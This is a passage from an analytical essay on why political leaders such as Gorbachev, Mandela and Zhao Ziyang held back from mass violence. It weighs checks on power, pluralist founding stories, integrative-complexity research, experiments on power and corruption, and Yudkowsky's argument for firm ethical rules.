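Several people made violence less likely that evening. The marchers gave the police no excuse to shoot, and stopping so many people would have meant heavy bloodshed. Masur's group gave local officials a respectable reason to hold back. The Soviet garrison had orders to stay in its barracks, so the East German authorities could not expect it to rescue them if they lost control. Hackenberg took responsibility for a decision his superiors could have punished him for. Luck also helped, since Honecker might have told him to go ahead.

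Words and sheer numbers can't be the whole explanation for the restraint in Leipzig, though a historian quoted by the German broadcaster DW says they "effectively disarmed" the authorities. The crowds in Beijing had been larger. Residents there blocked the troops when they first tried to enter the city in May, and General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters. China's leaders removed him from command, waited two weeks and sent in soldiers who would shoot. In Leipzig, the hesitation of local commanders was enough partly because nobody in Berlin overruled them.

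### What happened to Zhao, Dubček and Gorbachev

Zhao Ziyang was general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party in 1989, formally its highest post. As the protests in Beijing grew, he argued for compromise and political reform at leadership meetings on 13, 16 and 17 May. One other member of the party's top committee, Hu Qili, supported him. But Deng Xiaoping and seven other party elders held the real authority, and Deng warned that if the unrest continued the leaders might end up under house arrest. The elders imposed martial law on 20 May and stripped Zhao of his power. He was kept under house arrest until he died in 2005.

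Zhao fails the test of means because he could not have ordered the army in or kept it out. Deng chaired the commission that commanded it. But Zhao knew he would probably lose his post if he opposed Deng. The party had removed his predecessor, Hu Yaobang, two years earlier for being too tolerant of liberal ideas. Zhao's fate also shows a weakness in counting veto players, because the people who could overrule China's general secretary used that power in favour of a massacre.

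Alexander Dubček, the Communist leader behind the Prague Spring, had a similar choice in 1968. Brezhnev spent months pressing him to restore censorship and suppress the new political clubs, and he mostly declined. After the Soviet invasion in August, he and his colleagues told their army not to resist. This probably saved many lives, but the army could not have won anyway. Gustáv Husák replaced him as party leader in April 1969 and kept the post for eighteen years by giving Moscow what it wanted. Dubček was not consistent, though. In August 1969, as chairman of parliament, he signed an emergency law giving the police more power over demonstrators. He later lost his party membership and worked for the forestry service.

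Gorbachev resigned on 25 December 1991, as the Soviet Union was ceasing to exist. Hertle argues in *The Fall of the Wall* that the opening of the Berlin Wall sped up the decay of the Soviet empire, which collapsed within two years. But Gorbachev's restraint in Eastern Europe was only one cause of his fall. The economy was failing, Yeltsin had become a powerful rival, and the violence in Baku and Vilnius had made the republics more eager to leave. When Gorbachev ran for president of Russia in 1996, he won about half a percent of the vote.

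Chinese leaders have studied that collapse closely. Deng's younger son told an American acquaintance that his father thought Gorbachev an idiot, apparently for loosening political control before fixing the economy. Party researchers also blamed economic stagnation and a rigid, isolated party, so force was not the only lesson they drew. But in leaked remarks from December 2012, soon after becoming party leader, Xi Jinping complained that nobody had been man enough to resist when the Soviet party fell. He also criticised the decision to take the Soviet army out of the party's control. If rulers conclude from Gorbachev's fate that they will lose the whole state if they give way, they will put a higher value on G in their own crisis.

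### Who is left in power

If restraint makes leaders more likely to lose power, those who stay in power are not a fair sample of those who gained it. Suppose that, of a hundred leaders, half would shoot to survive a crisis and half would not. Those who shoot have an 80 percent chance of surviving each crisis, and those who refuse have a 50 percent chance. After three crises, about 26 of the first group and six of the second remain. Four out of five survivors are now willing to shoot, although no leader's character has changed.

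This could explain some of the evidence that people usually attribute to the corrupting effect of power, such as the mass killings that revolutionary leaders in Kim's data began after a decade in office. Power may have made these leaders worse, but gentler revolutionaries may also have lost office by then.

The model holds only if killing is a good way to keep power. Van der Maat's theory implies that killing protects leaders against rivals inside the regime, though it may provoke enemies outside. Ten leaders were responsible for the twelve cases on his list. Seven of them, including Mao, Suharto of Indonesia and Omar al-Bashir of Sudan, were still in power five years after the killing began. That is fairly long, since half of authoritarian leaders last no more than six years in all. But some of the seven may have been secure enough to survive without killing anyone. The other three include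 Pol Pot, whom a Vietnamese invasion overthrew in under four years, and the Rwandan government of 1994, which lost its war within months.

Washington and Mandela show that restraint can also help a leader. Washington became the obvious choice for president partly because he had given up command of his army in 1783, and every elector voted for him in 1789. Mandela's appeals for calm after Hani's murder made him look like the head of the country a year before he became president, and his party then won easily. Both men had the support of people who could reward them for restraint. Large crowds supported Zhao, but they had no vote in the party.

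Restraint is more likely to last where leaders need voters, because a reputation for it can win them office. The same reputation can end the career of a leader who answers to a few frightened colleagues. Good conduct is also weaker evidence of character in an elected leader, because it is more likely to serve his interests.

### People who faced the same constraints

Zhao opposed martial law and Li Peng, the prime minister, supported it, although they sat on the same committee, under the same elders, and faced the same crowds. Their interests differed, since Li stood to gain from Zhao's fall and a crackdown would have ruined Zhao's reforms. But by 17 May Zhao could have protected himself by giving way to Deng, and he did not.

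Gorbachev was in Beijing that same day. When a journalist asked what he would do about similar demonstrations in Moscow, he said he would look for political methods. Both he and Deng ran one-party states with large armies, and both wanted Western money and technology. Deng accepted the sanctions that followed the massacre and seems to have judged correctly that most of them would be temporary. The Soviet Union was in deeper economic trouble, so Gorbachev had more to lose by using force, but he could still have used it.

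Gorbachev had also helped create the constraints he faced. He had persuaded the Politburo to agree in advance not to send troops into Eastern Europe, and his reforms produced the elected parliament that investigated the killings in Tbilisi. By courting Western governments, he gave them more support to withhold. Each of these steps made using force politically riskier for him later. To explain his restraint by these constraints alone, one would still have to explain why he created them.

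Mugabe weakened a check on his power when he arranged to create the Fifth Brigade outside the normal army command, more than two years before it began killing civilians. How leaders treat the checks on their power in quieter years may therefore reveal more about them than how they behave in a crisis, when those checks may leave them little choice.

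## Did pluralist values make the difference?

Zhao Ziyang and Li Peng faced the same constraints in May 1989 and took opposite sides on martial law. One possible reason for such differences is that some leaders hold pluralist values. The term covers a view about values and a view about people, and a leader can hold either without the other.

### Moral and political pluralism

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin, the best-known defender of moral pluralism, held that liberty, equality, justice and mercy are all real goods, that they conflict, and that no formula ranks them in every case. No society could fully realise all of them, even in principle. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), he blamed "the slaughter of individuals on the altars of the great historical ideals" on the belief that all good things must fit together in one final solution. Anyone who thinks a perfect and permanent society is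 within reach can justify almost any sacrifice to achieve it, because the benefits would never end.

Political pluralism is the view that a nation consists of several groups, all of which belong to it and have a claim on the state.

The reasoning that leads an idealist to mass killing is roughly this:

1. Our goal matters more than anything else.
2. These people stand in its way.
3. So we may remove them.

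A moral pluralist rejects the first step. If no single goal outranks everything else, the deaths still count as a loss, however good the goal is. A political pluralist objects that the goal was supposed to be the good of the nation, and these people are part of the nation, so killing them would work against the goal.

Neither objection always holds. Berlin accepted that desperate situations might call for terrible acts, so moral pluralism makes mass killing harder to justify but does not forbid it. Political pluralism protects only the kinds of group it recognises. The Soviet Union was officially a state of many nationalities, but that did not protect the richer peasants whom Stalin set out to eliminate as a class.

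Nyerere and Washington show that a leader can hold one of the two views without the other. Nyerere treated all of Tanzania's peoples as citizens, but pursued one plan for them and forced millions into villages. Washington balanced competing claims at Newburgh, but gave the Iroquois no comparable hearing.

### Straus's search for genocides that did not happen

Kim found a significantly higher risk of mass killing only among revolutionary leaders with exclusionary ideologies, which suggests that political pluralism matters. Scott Straus's work on Africa gives more detail about how it might matter. In *Making and Unmaking Nations* (2015), Straus applied the approach of his earlier article, *Retreating from the Brink*, to five countries where existing theories would have predicted a risk of genocide. He also surveyed the other major cases of large-scale violence in Africa since decolonisation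 and built a database of presidential speeches from 1960 to 2005.

| Country | Conflict | Founding story | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Côte d'Ivoire | Rebellion from 2002, disputed election in 2010 | A hospitable country of many peoples | Massacres, no genocide |
| Mali | Tuareg rebellion, 1990–96 | Many peoples who settle disputes by dialogue | Massacres, no genocide |
| Senegal | Separatist war in Casamance from 1982 | Pluralism and accommodation | Long, low-level war |
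| Sudan | Rebellion in Darfur from 2003 | An Arab and Islamic nation | Genocide |
| Rwanda | Invasion by mainly Tutsi rebels, 1990–94 | The Hutu majority's liberation from Tutsi rule | Genocide |

A country's founding story is what its early leaders said about whom the state was for and what it should achieve. Straus thinks it shapes how later leaders understand a war. If the state belongs to one group, a rebellion by another can look like an attack by that whole group on the nation. Rebels in a state that belongs to everyone are criminals or citizens with a grievance, and their relatives are still citizens. The story also affects what soldiers and voters will accept.

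Straus treats stories as only part of the explanation. *Killing Campaigns*, a summary of his project for the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation, lists two other findings. Leaders are more willing to use mass violence, and the public more willing to accept it, when a war seems more threatening. Some economies also reward moderation. Côte d'Ivoire depended on cocoa, much of it grown by the immigrants and northerners whom extremists wanted to drive out. Staniland, a political scientist who reviewed the book, summarises its argument this way: ideas lay the foundations for genocide, but lead to it only when the situation pushes leaders to escalate.

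Another review, *Scott Straus, Making and Unmaking Nations*, highlights Straus's point that the perpetrators may not have intended genocide from the start. If so, asking a leader in peacetime whether he would ever order genocide would tell us little, because he might sincerely say no. His view of who belongs to the nation might tell us more.

### Mali and Rwanda

Mali and Rwanda are useful to compare because their crises began in similar ways. In 1990 each had a president who had come to power in a coup and was under pressure to allow multiparty elections. That June, Tuareg fighters, many of them back from exile in Libya, attacked government posts in northern Mali. In October the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), made up largely of Tutsi refugees and their children, invaded Rwanda from Uganda. Both rebel groups came from a minority whose aristocrats had once dominated their neighbours, so their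 enemies could easily claim that they wanted to restore the old order. In both countries, government forces or their allies killed civilians from the rebels' group. Mali's government signed a peace agreement in 1992 and Rwanda's did so in 1993, but both agreements were in serious trouble by the spring of 1994.

In Mali, army deserters helped form Ganda Koy, a militia of settled people along the Niger river that called for driving the nomads out. Some soldiers joined its attacks, and hundreds of Tuareg and Arab civilians died. But the president, Alpha Oumar Konaré, did not adopt the militia's aim. His government held public meetings around the country, let local leaders negotiate truces, and took former rebels into the army. In March 1996 the former enemies burned about 3,000 weapons in Timbuktu.

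In Rwanda, somebody shot down President Juvénal Habyarimana's plane on 6 April 1994. The extremists who took over the government used soldiers, militias and local officials to hunt down Tutsi across the country, and killed at least half a million people in about a hundred days.

Straus's explanation fits this contrast well. Rwanda's first president, Grégoire Kayibanda, had built the republic on the idea that democracy meant rule by the Hutu majority. In 1994 the extremists could present the killing as a defence of the Hutu revolution. Ganda Koy had no such founding story. It had to persuade Malians that the Tuareg were foreigners after Mali's leaders had said the opposite for three decades.

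But the threats were very different. The Tuareg were a small minority, most of them lived hundreds of kilometres from the capital, and they had no prospect of capturing it, whereas the RPF took Kigali in July 1994. Mali's founding story had also not protected the Tuareg in 1963 and 1964, when the army of Mali's first president, Modibo Keïta, crushed an earlier rebellion with great brutality towards civilians. So the comparison supports Straus's argument, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the story and how much from the weaker threat.

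Côte d'Ivoire is a better test of the story because the threat was greater. Rebels seized the northern half of the country in 2002, and supporters of President Laurent Gbagbo attacked northerners and immigrants. About 3,000 people died in the fighting after the 2010 election, but nobody tried to destroy northerners as a group. But French soldiers and United Nations peacekeepers were there for most of this period, and the cocoa economy gave the government another reason to hold back.

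### Objections to the founding story

Straus's choice of founding stories has the same hindsight problem as Harff's coding of exclusionary ideologies. From the mid-1990s President Henri Konan Bédié of Côte d'Ivoire promoted *ivoirité*, a doctrine of true Ivorian identity that treated many northerners as outsiders. If genocide had followed, scholars would probably have called *ivoirité* the decisive narrative and dismissed the older one as rhetoric. Straus's speech database partly answers this objection, because the presidents made many of the speeches long before the crises. The survey of other African cases also makes it harder to choose only convenient examples. But a researcher still has to decide which of a country's competing stories counts as the founding one.

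Another objection is that leaders preach pluralism when they are too weak to do anything else. No ethnic group is a majority in Côte d'Ivoire, Mali or Senegal, so a president who claimed the state for his own people would have made enemies of most of the population. Hutu made up about 85 percent of Rwandans, so Kayibanda could exclude the rest without that risk. On this view, the ethnic balance that led presidents to preach pluralism also made genocide impractical. Sudan is the best counterexample. In the 1956 census, only about 39 percent of its people identified as Arab, but its leaders still tried to build an Arab and Islamic nation and fought decades of war over it.

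Straus told the Fletcher Forum that genocide has not historically happened where leaders really value an ethnically and religiously plural nation. Official pluralism is not enough. Ethiopia's 1995 constitution gives sovereignty to the country's "nations, nationalities and peoples" and allows them to secede, but Abiy's government still kept food and medicine out of Tigray. Whether that was genocide is disputed, but the constitution did not prevent mass death. A leader's real beliefs may differ from his country's constitution, but inferring them from whether he kills makes the explanation circular, so we need a measure of pluralism that doesn't depend on the outcome.

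### Tetlock's model and the scoring of speeches

The psychologist Philip Tetlock developed a model that links moral pluralism to the complexity of people's thinking, which researchers can measure. It predicts that people will think about a political issue in more complex ways when it brings two of their values into conflict, if they care about both values about equally and cannot maximise both. Someone who cares about only one of the values can simply choose it.

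Researchers measure this with a score for integrative complexity. Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock (2003), in *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance*, explain that the score has two components. Differentiation means recognising more than one legitimate viewpoint or aspect of an issue, and integration means seeing how these are connected. Trained coders score paragraphs from 1 to 7. Suppose a government wants to flood a valley for a dam and the people living there refuse to leave. These invented statements would receive roughly the following scores:

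| Score | Statement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The dam will save the country, and anyone who opposes it is a traitor. |
| 3 | The cities need the water. The valley's people also have a fair claim to land their families have always farmed. |
| 5 | We can't fill the whole reservoir and keep the villages, so we should build a smaller dam and accept dearer water. |
| 7 | Each side will give up more if it trusts the other, and trust depends on past bargains. If we force this dam through, we weaken the trust that every later compromise over land and water will need. |

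Scores of 2, 4 and 6 are for statements in between. Researchers draw at least five paragraphs at random for each person and period, and average the scores. Coders qualify only when their scores correlate at 0.85 or higher with an expert's. Computers are faster, but Suedfeld (2010), in *The Complexity Construct in Political Psychology*, concludes that they lose too much accuracy to replace human coders in predicting how a crisis will end.

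The evidence for Tetlock's model is fairly good. In one of his experiments, moderate liberals who valued both equality and their own prosperity showed the most complex reasoning about paying higher taxes to help the poor. Moderate conservatives who valued both national defence and their own prosperity showed the most complex reasoning about paying higher taxes for defence. Tetlock (1984) and related studies also score the complexity of politicians' reasoning. In the United States, Britain and Canada, politicians moderately left of centre tended to score higher than those further to the left or right. Tetlock attributes this to their having to balance freedom against equality, not to liberals being naturally subtler thinkers.

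Complexity also tends to fall before wars. Suedfeld and Tetlock found that leaders' scores dropped between the early and final phases of the crises that led to the First World War and the Korean War. Scores held steady or rose in the Agadir crisis of 1911, the Berlin blockade and the Cuban missile crisis, all of which ended without war. Before surprise attacks, the attacker's score fell but the victim's did not. A falling score is therefore a useful warning sign, but it doesn't show that simple thinking causes attacks, because a leader who has already decided to attack no longer needs to weigh the alternatives.

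### Gorbachev and the revolutionaries

In *Failed Leader or Successful Peacemaker* (1996), Wallace, Suedfeld and Thachuk applied the method to more than 3,000 paragraphs from Gorbachev's public statements. His complexity scores were low from 1985 to 1987, peaked in 1989 and then declined. They were generally higher on foreign policy than on domestic matters.

This fits his conduct surprisingly well. His scores were low in 1987, when he defended the invasion of Czechoslovakia, and peaked in the year he let Eastern Europe leave Soviet control. They were falling when he approved the operation in Baku and issued his ultimatum to Lithuania, and both actions concerned domestic affairs, where he tended to score lower.

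But stress could explain the decline equally well. Complexity usually falls under severe and prolonged pressure, and by 1990 Gorbachev was losing control of the economy and the republics. Fear for the Soviet Union may have led him both to use force and to speak more simply. The peak is also ambiguous, because he persuaded the Politburo early in 1989 not to intervene and may have spent the rest of the year explaining a decision he had already made.

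A leader can also feign complexity to appear reasonable. Wallace and colleagues found no significant difference in complexity between Gorbachev's statements to foreign, elite Soviet and general Soviet audiences, which is some evidence that he wasn't doing this. His statements also became less complex as his troubles grew, when appearing reasonable might have helped him most. Neither point is conclusive, because all the statements were public.

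The results for revolutionaries are harder to connect with restraint. In 1976 Suedfeld and Dennis Rank compared what revolutionary leaders wrote and said before and after taking power. Suedfeld and colleagues report that the leaders with lasting success were those whose statements were relatively simple in opposition and became more complex in office. Those who did not make the change were more likely to lose their positions or the respect of later generations. This makes sense, since rebels need a clear enemy, while governments have to balance competing demands. But keeping power does not require restraint, as Stalin and Mao both held it until they died.

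The study also warns against judging a revolutionary by his early pamphlets, because those who later adapted well to government had sounded single-minded too.

### Complexity without pluralism about people

A leader who planned to clear the valley by force might say, "People will die, and I understand why the farmers will fight. But a slow removal would cause more suffering than a quick one, and the cities can't wait." This statement would score about 5 for complexity because it recognises opposing claims and weighs them against each other, even though the leader has decided to kill people. The score measures how someone reasons, whatever he concludes. Suedfeld and colleagues say that complexity is morally neutral.

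In the American Civil War, the Confederate general Robert E. Lee fought for a state built on slavery, yet he scored 4.60 for integrative complexity at Antietam, a battle that left more than 20,000 men dead, wounded or missing. His score fell to 1.50 only when he was losing in 1864. Before the war, radical abolitionists scored lower than moderates who opposed slavery but also wanted to preserve the Union. *Flattering and Unflattering Personality Portraits of Integratively Simple and Complex Managers* (Tetlock, Peterson and Berry, 1993) notes that these moderates favoured compromises that would have allowed slavery to continue in many states.

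None of these people was ordering the mass killing of civilians, so the cases do not show that complex thinkers are as likely to do that as anyone else. But they do show that moral pluralism can fail on its own, because a leader can weigh many values carefully and still leave out the people who will suffer most. The centrists treated slavery as one consideration among several in a bargain between free citizens, and gave enslaved people no say in it.

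A speaker's power also affects the scores. Canadian members of parliament gave more complex speeches when they belonged to the governing party, and speeches on both sides became more complex when the government lacked a majority and had to make deals. That supports the suspicion that politicians sound like pluralists when they need other people's votes. Gorbachev fits this pattern less well, since his complexity scores fell as he lost power. Weak leaders may think in more complex ways when they need allies but more simply when they fear collapse.

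### What Gorbachev and Mandela believed

Gorbachev became more of a pluralist in office. *Gorbachev and Lenin* (Groth and Britton, 1993) describes his break with the older Soviet idea of a powerful, ruthless and cunning imperialist enemy, which had helped to justify terror. At the United Nations in December 1988, Gorbachev called freedom of choice a universal principle that should have no exceptions. If he believed this, he would have found it hard to send tanks into Warsaw.

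He did not apply the principle to Lithuania, and political pluralism may be part of the reason. He saw the Lithuanians as members of a Soviet family of nations, so he did not want to destroy or expel them, but he did not want them to leave either. Mali and Senegal also fought to keep regions that wanted independence. Telling people they belong protects them from removal, but it can also become a reason to hold them by force. To avoid this, a leader needs some further belief, such as that a group may decide for itself whether it belongs.

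Mandela is better evidence for the pluralist explanation because he held pluralist views nearly forty years before he needed white investors and generals. As a young man in the 1940s he opposed working closely with Indians and white communists. By the early 1950s he had changed his mind, and in 1955 the ANC and its allies adopted the Freedom Charter, which declared that South Africa belonged to everyone who lived in it, "black and white". The Charter's approach brought the movement allies, but in 1959 a group that objected to it left to found the Pan Africanist Congress (PAC), which competed with the ANC for angry young Africans.

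The PAC is a useful comparison because it fought the same government and was weaker than the ANC. Its leader, Robert Sobukwe, said that anyone loyal to Africa could count as an African, so its doctrine was not simply hostile to whites. But in the early 1990s its armed wing deliberately attacked white civilians, killing eleven people at a church in Cape Town in July 1993. The ANC had killed civilians too, as in the Pretoria bombing, and it had more to gain from the coming election. Still, the PAC's attacks show that military weakness alone did not produce restraint towards whites. The ANC's long-standing belief that whites belonged in the country probably helped restrain it, and after Hani's murder Mandela could appeal to this belief, which his followers had heard for decades.

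## Did personal humility make the difference?

A leader can believe that every group belongs to the nation and still be certain that he alone knows what the nation needs. Nyerere came close to that certainty when he ordered millions of people into villages. Humility might have restrained him, but people use the word for at least four traits, and some of those traits would do little to stop a massacre.

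### Four traits called humility

A leader with modest self-regard does not think himself better or more important than other people. He may be slower to avenge an insult, but he can still think his cause is worth any number of lives, including his own. Visitors often described Pol Pot as gentle and self-effacing.

Doubt about one's own judgement is more useful. A leader who thinks he may have misread a threat has a reason to seek contrary advice and to prefer reversible steps over irreversible ones such as killing. But a leader who doubts his own toughness may defer to a general who has no doubts.

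A leader who is willing to be overruled obeys a court, a cabinet or a party even when he is sure it is wrong. Like any check on a leader, this protects civilians only if the people who overrule him are less willing to kill than he is, and the elders who overruled Zhao Ziyang were more willing.

A leader with little desire for power has less to gain from having people shot to keep himself in office. But that does not restrain him if he would kill to save his programme, and a leader who dislikes exercising power may fail to control his own security forces.

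### Scoring leaders from their words

Heads of state rarely sit personality tests, so psychologists analyse what they say. *The Psychological Assessment of Political Leaders*, a handbook edited by Jerrold Post, has chapters on several methods. In David Winter's method, coders measure motives by counting references to achievement (doing something well), affiliation (friendly relations) and power (having an impact on others), then comparing the totals with those of other leaders. Margaret Hermann scores traits, preferably from interviews because leaders have less help with their answers than with speeches. Walter Weintraub counts verbal habits, such as qualifiers ("I think") and words like "but" that take back part of what the speaker has just said. Stephen Walker codes beliefs about politics, such as whether the world is hostile and how far a leader can control events.

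Hermann's scores come closest to measuring humility. In her scheme, leaders who score higher for complex thinking than for self-confidence tend to be open to new information, which resembles doubt about their own judgement. Leaders who want power and believe they can control events tend to challenge limits on their authority, the opposite of being willing to be overruled.

Winter, Hermann, Weintraub and Walker published a profile of Gorbachev and the American president George H. W. Bush in 1991. Both men scored high on achievement and affiliation and were not unusually concerned with power. Winter had earlier found that American presidents who spoke more about power in their inaugural addresses were more likely to go to war, while those who spoke more about affiliation were more likely to reach arms agreements. The two men's scores therefore suggested that they would rather cooperate than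 fight.

This fits Gorbachev's conduct in Eastern Europe, which was already well known by 1991. Bush is a better test because he had a similar profile but was much more willing to use force. He invaded Panama in December 1989 and went to war in January 1991 to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Those wars suggest that we cannot tell from a modest score for power whether a leader will send in troops.

More generally, the methods are weak because a flexible profile can explain almost any record after the event. Winter (2011) used one to explain puzzles in Barack Obama's first two years as president. A stricter test would be to score many leaders before their crises and then count how many used force.

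Mandela would be hard to study with these methods because the government kept his words from the public for most of his imprisonment. A psychologist would have to compare his courtroom speeches from the 1960s with his broadcasts from the 1990s, and could not easily tell whether he had changed or was speaking differently because his audience had.

Personality also matters more in some decisions than in others. *Who Leads Matters*, by Hermann, Preston and colleagues, distinguishes decisions made by a single leader from those made by a group or a coalition, and notes that the same government can move between these from one issue to the next. Gorbachev's character probably mattered more to policy on Eastern Europe than to local officials' decision to send troops into the square in Tbilisi.

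### Two very confident men

Gorbachev set out to reform a superpower and was sure he could keep control of the process. When Chernyaev told him that the Baltic peoples wanted to leave the Soviet Union, Gorbachev didn't believe it. His appetite for power is hard to judge. In early 1990 he gave up the Communist Party's guaranteed monopoly on power, but he also took a new, stronger presidency and had parliament elect him to it instead of facing the voters. That autumn parliament gave him wide powers to rule by decree.

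Gorbachev could change his mind, though slowly. In 1987 he was still defending the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia, but in December 1989 his government joined its allies in condemning it.

Mandela was courteous, joked about himself and often said that he was no saint. He was also very sure of his judgement. In the mid-1980s he began talks with the government from prison without asking the ANC's leaders, because he expected them to refuse. In his autobiography, *Long Walk to Freedom*, he wrote that a leader must sometimes move ahead of the flock.

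According to the journalist John Carlin, the ANC's executive later decided to drop the old Afrikaner anthem, and Mandela made it reverse the decision because he thought dropping the anthem would needlessly humiliate whites. But when his colleagues disagreed with his 1993 proposal to let fourteen-year-olds vote, he gave it up. So he was willing to be overruled on other questions but not on reconciliation, where deferring to his party would have led him to concede less to whites.

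Confidence may even have helped Mandela and Gorbachev refuse force. Mandela faced crowds who wanted guns, and Gorbachev's colleagues warned him that he was losing the alliance. A leader with more self-doubt might have given in.

### What power does to people in experiments

Observing real leaders cannot easily show whether power corrupts, because corrupt people may be more likely to seek power. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues avoided this problem in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* by assigning power at random to students at a Swiss business school.

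In their first experiment, 162 of 478 students became leaders, and each decided once how to divide real money with one or three followers in the same room. Leaders could leave the payments unchanged, share more generously, or take 50 points at a total cost of 60 to their followers. Some leaders could also take 150 points at a total cost of 180. The table shows the estimated probability that a leader took one of the selfish options.

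| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

In the second experiment, 168 leaders each made fifteen decisions, in three stages of five. Beforehand, the students said what a responsible leader should do. Only 3 percent chose the selfish option, and the experimenters told everyone the result. All leaders began with one follower. A random group of 72 received two more followers in the second stage and the option of taking 150 points in the third.

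Leaders with extra power were more likely to break the standard they had endorsed. Among leaders who had not called the selfish choice responsible, 47 percent of those with low power never made that choice in the last two stages, compared with 19 percent of those with high power. Leaders who scored high on a test of honesty took less at first, but Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of power.

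They explain the result with a simple model. A leader who takes an amount x gets

U(x) = L + lx − c(p) × max(x − n, 0)

L is what he starts with, l is his gain from each unit he takes, and n is the most that other people consider acceptable. Beyond n, he also feels guilt c(p) for each unit, which falls as his power p rises. Suppose l is 5. He stops at n if his guilt per unit is 6, but takes as much as he can if more power lowers it to 4. A fairly small change in guilt can therefore produce a large change in conduct.

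But the experiments did not measure guilt, and there are more ordinary explanations. With three followers, each of them lost 20 points instead of 60 when the leader chose the 50-point option, so leaders may have felt that they were doing less harm. The fourth option also tripled the possible gain. In the second experiment, the estimated chance that a high-power leader would be selfish in all five decisions of a stage rose from 20 to 25 percent when followers were added, and then to 39 percent when the larger prize appeared. This increase looks at least partly like a response to a larger temptation. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge the problem of thinly spread harm, but point out that real leaders who raid public funds also take a little from each of many people.

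They also measured testosterone in saliva. Power increased selfish choices in leaders with high and low testosterone, but the effect was more than twice as large in those with high testosterone. Men had on average over five times as much testosterone as women, so most people with high levels were men. The analysis accounted for sex, but 168 leaders is a small sample for separating its effect from that of testosterone. Mead and colleagues (2018) built on the result by proposing that power makes people feel more entitled, especially if their testosterone is high.

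DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues found more encouraging evidence about character in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012). They surveyed 173 working adults and ran an experiment with 102 students, measuring each person's moral identity, or how important traits such as fairness and compassion were to their sense of self. In the experiment, some students wrote about a time when they had felt powerful and others wrote about an ordinary day. Each then chose how many points, up to ten, to take from a shared pool. Students who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. Among those who wrote about feeling powerful, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5.

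A strong moral identity seemed to protect people from the effect of power, whereas honesty in the Swiss study did not. The studies differed in their methods as well as in the traits they measured. The Swiss results deserve more weight on this point, because remembering power is a poor substitute for having it, and experiments that try to change behaviour with a short writing task generally have a weak replication record.

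A later experiment partly supports them. In *Does Power Corrupt the Mind?* (2019), Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues again varied the number of followers and payment options. Leaders with more options could and did act more selfishly, while leaders with more followers reasoned about moral problems in a less principled way. The experiment didn't test the finding on testosterone. According to *Interpersonal Power*, a critical review of the field, power may change people but also frees them to act on the character they already have, and its effects on conduct are not always bad.

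Little of this carries over directly to heads of state. The Swiss leaders earned an average of about $16 in the first experiment and $59 in the second, and they faced no rivals, no courts and no danger if they lost power. A president has far more to gain, but ordering deaths should also cause him far more guilt than taking a few dollars from a classmate would, and nobody can tell from these games whether the gain or the guilt grows faster.

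The games also tested greed, which murderous idealists often lack. Stalin could have had any luxury he wanted, but he used his position mainly to get more power and destroy supposed enemies. Still, the experiments show that people with no record of misconduct can quickly break a standard they have just endorsed, which should worry anyone who relies on a leader's good intentions.

### Yudkowsky's case for fixed prohibitions

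In his 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes a safeguard for people who cannot trust their good intentions. He suggests that evolution favoured people who sincerely believed the tribe would be better off under their leadership, but who used power for themselves once they had it. If so, feeling that it would be right to seize power is weak evidence that it is. Someone who knows this should adopt a rule such as "do not murder, even for the good of the tribe" and keep it even when his own reasoning favours an exception.

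Suppose a leader will face a hundred situations in which killing is an option, and killing is right in only one. He recognises that one, but power has distorted his judgement, so he also approves killing in a tenth of the others. He will approve killing about eleven times, about ten of them wrongly. Unless the one justified killing does about ten times as much good as each unjustified killing does harm, he would do better to refuse every time.

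The evolutionary story is speculative, but the argument depends only on the claim that power distorts judgement. A commenter on the essay doubted even that. He wrote that a builder who does favours for his friends is a good friend, while a politician who does the same is corrupt. On this view, power increases the harm done by habits that people already had. Another commenter thought the case for such rules rests not only on human corruption but also on how hard it is to predict the consequences of our actions.

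Yudkowsky argues in *Ethical Injunctions* that a leader who tries to allow for his own bias may fail, because the bias may also affect his recalculation. He adds that people who think they have outgrown an ethical rule nearly always want a more lenient one, though honest error correction would sometimes lead to a stricter one. A good test of a leader's reasoning, or one's own, is therefore whether it ever leads to a stricter rule.

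Another argument for firm rules does not depend on corruption. The *ethical injunction* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum, gives the example of a priest who hears a murderer's confession. Breaking the seal of confession might save a life, but murderers confess only because they expect priests to keep silent, so they would not confess to a priest known to make exceptions. Similarly, the promise of amnesty in South Africa could reassure the security forces only if they expected the ANC to keep it.

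Yudkowsky would not impose these prohibitions on an artificial mind that lacked the human tendency to be corrupted by power. Enhanced humans would presumably start with that tendency, so the argument would apply to them.

### Rules against killing and justified force

The main objection is that a firm rule against killing also forbids justified killing. A leader who would never use force could not have protected the Armenians in Baku from the mobs. Yudkowsky himself raises a hard case from the Second World War, when Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. They did not warn the watchman who had let them stay on board, because a warning might have endangered the mission, and eighteen people died. Yudkowsky writes that he "can't say a word against it", although he thinks Germany would probably not have built a bomb anyway. He also declines to endorse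 prohibitions that hold in every possible situation.

One answer is a narrower rule. Umkhonto's first orders forbade killing but allowed sabotage, which left Mandela a way to fight. A narrow rule is easier to reinterpret under pressure, though, and Umkhonto was killing bystanders by 1983.

Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay from April 2026, suggests another answer. He supports an international treaty, enforced by states, against building superintelligent AI, and opposes violence by individuals. He distinguishes state force from individual violence by whether people can predict and avoid it. In a state that works well, people know who may use force against them and how to avoid it.

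Whether people could keep themselves safe by obeying is a useful test for the cases of mass violence too. Gorbachev's decree on Baku was formally lawful, but residents who did not yet know of it when the shooting began could not have avoided the danger by obeying it. Villagers in Matabeleland could not make themselves safe from the Fifth Brigade by obeying either. Any policy of killing people for the group they belong to fails the test, since nothing they do can save them.

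The test works less well for rulers who write the law themselves. Yudkowsky accepts that predictable force can still be terribly unjust, and apartheid's pass laws are an example. The test also doesn't justify the ferry sabotage or Umkhonto, because resistance movements act outside the law by definition and need some other rule about whom they may harm.

### Feeling humble and binding oneself

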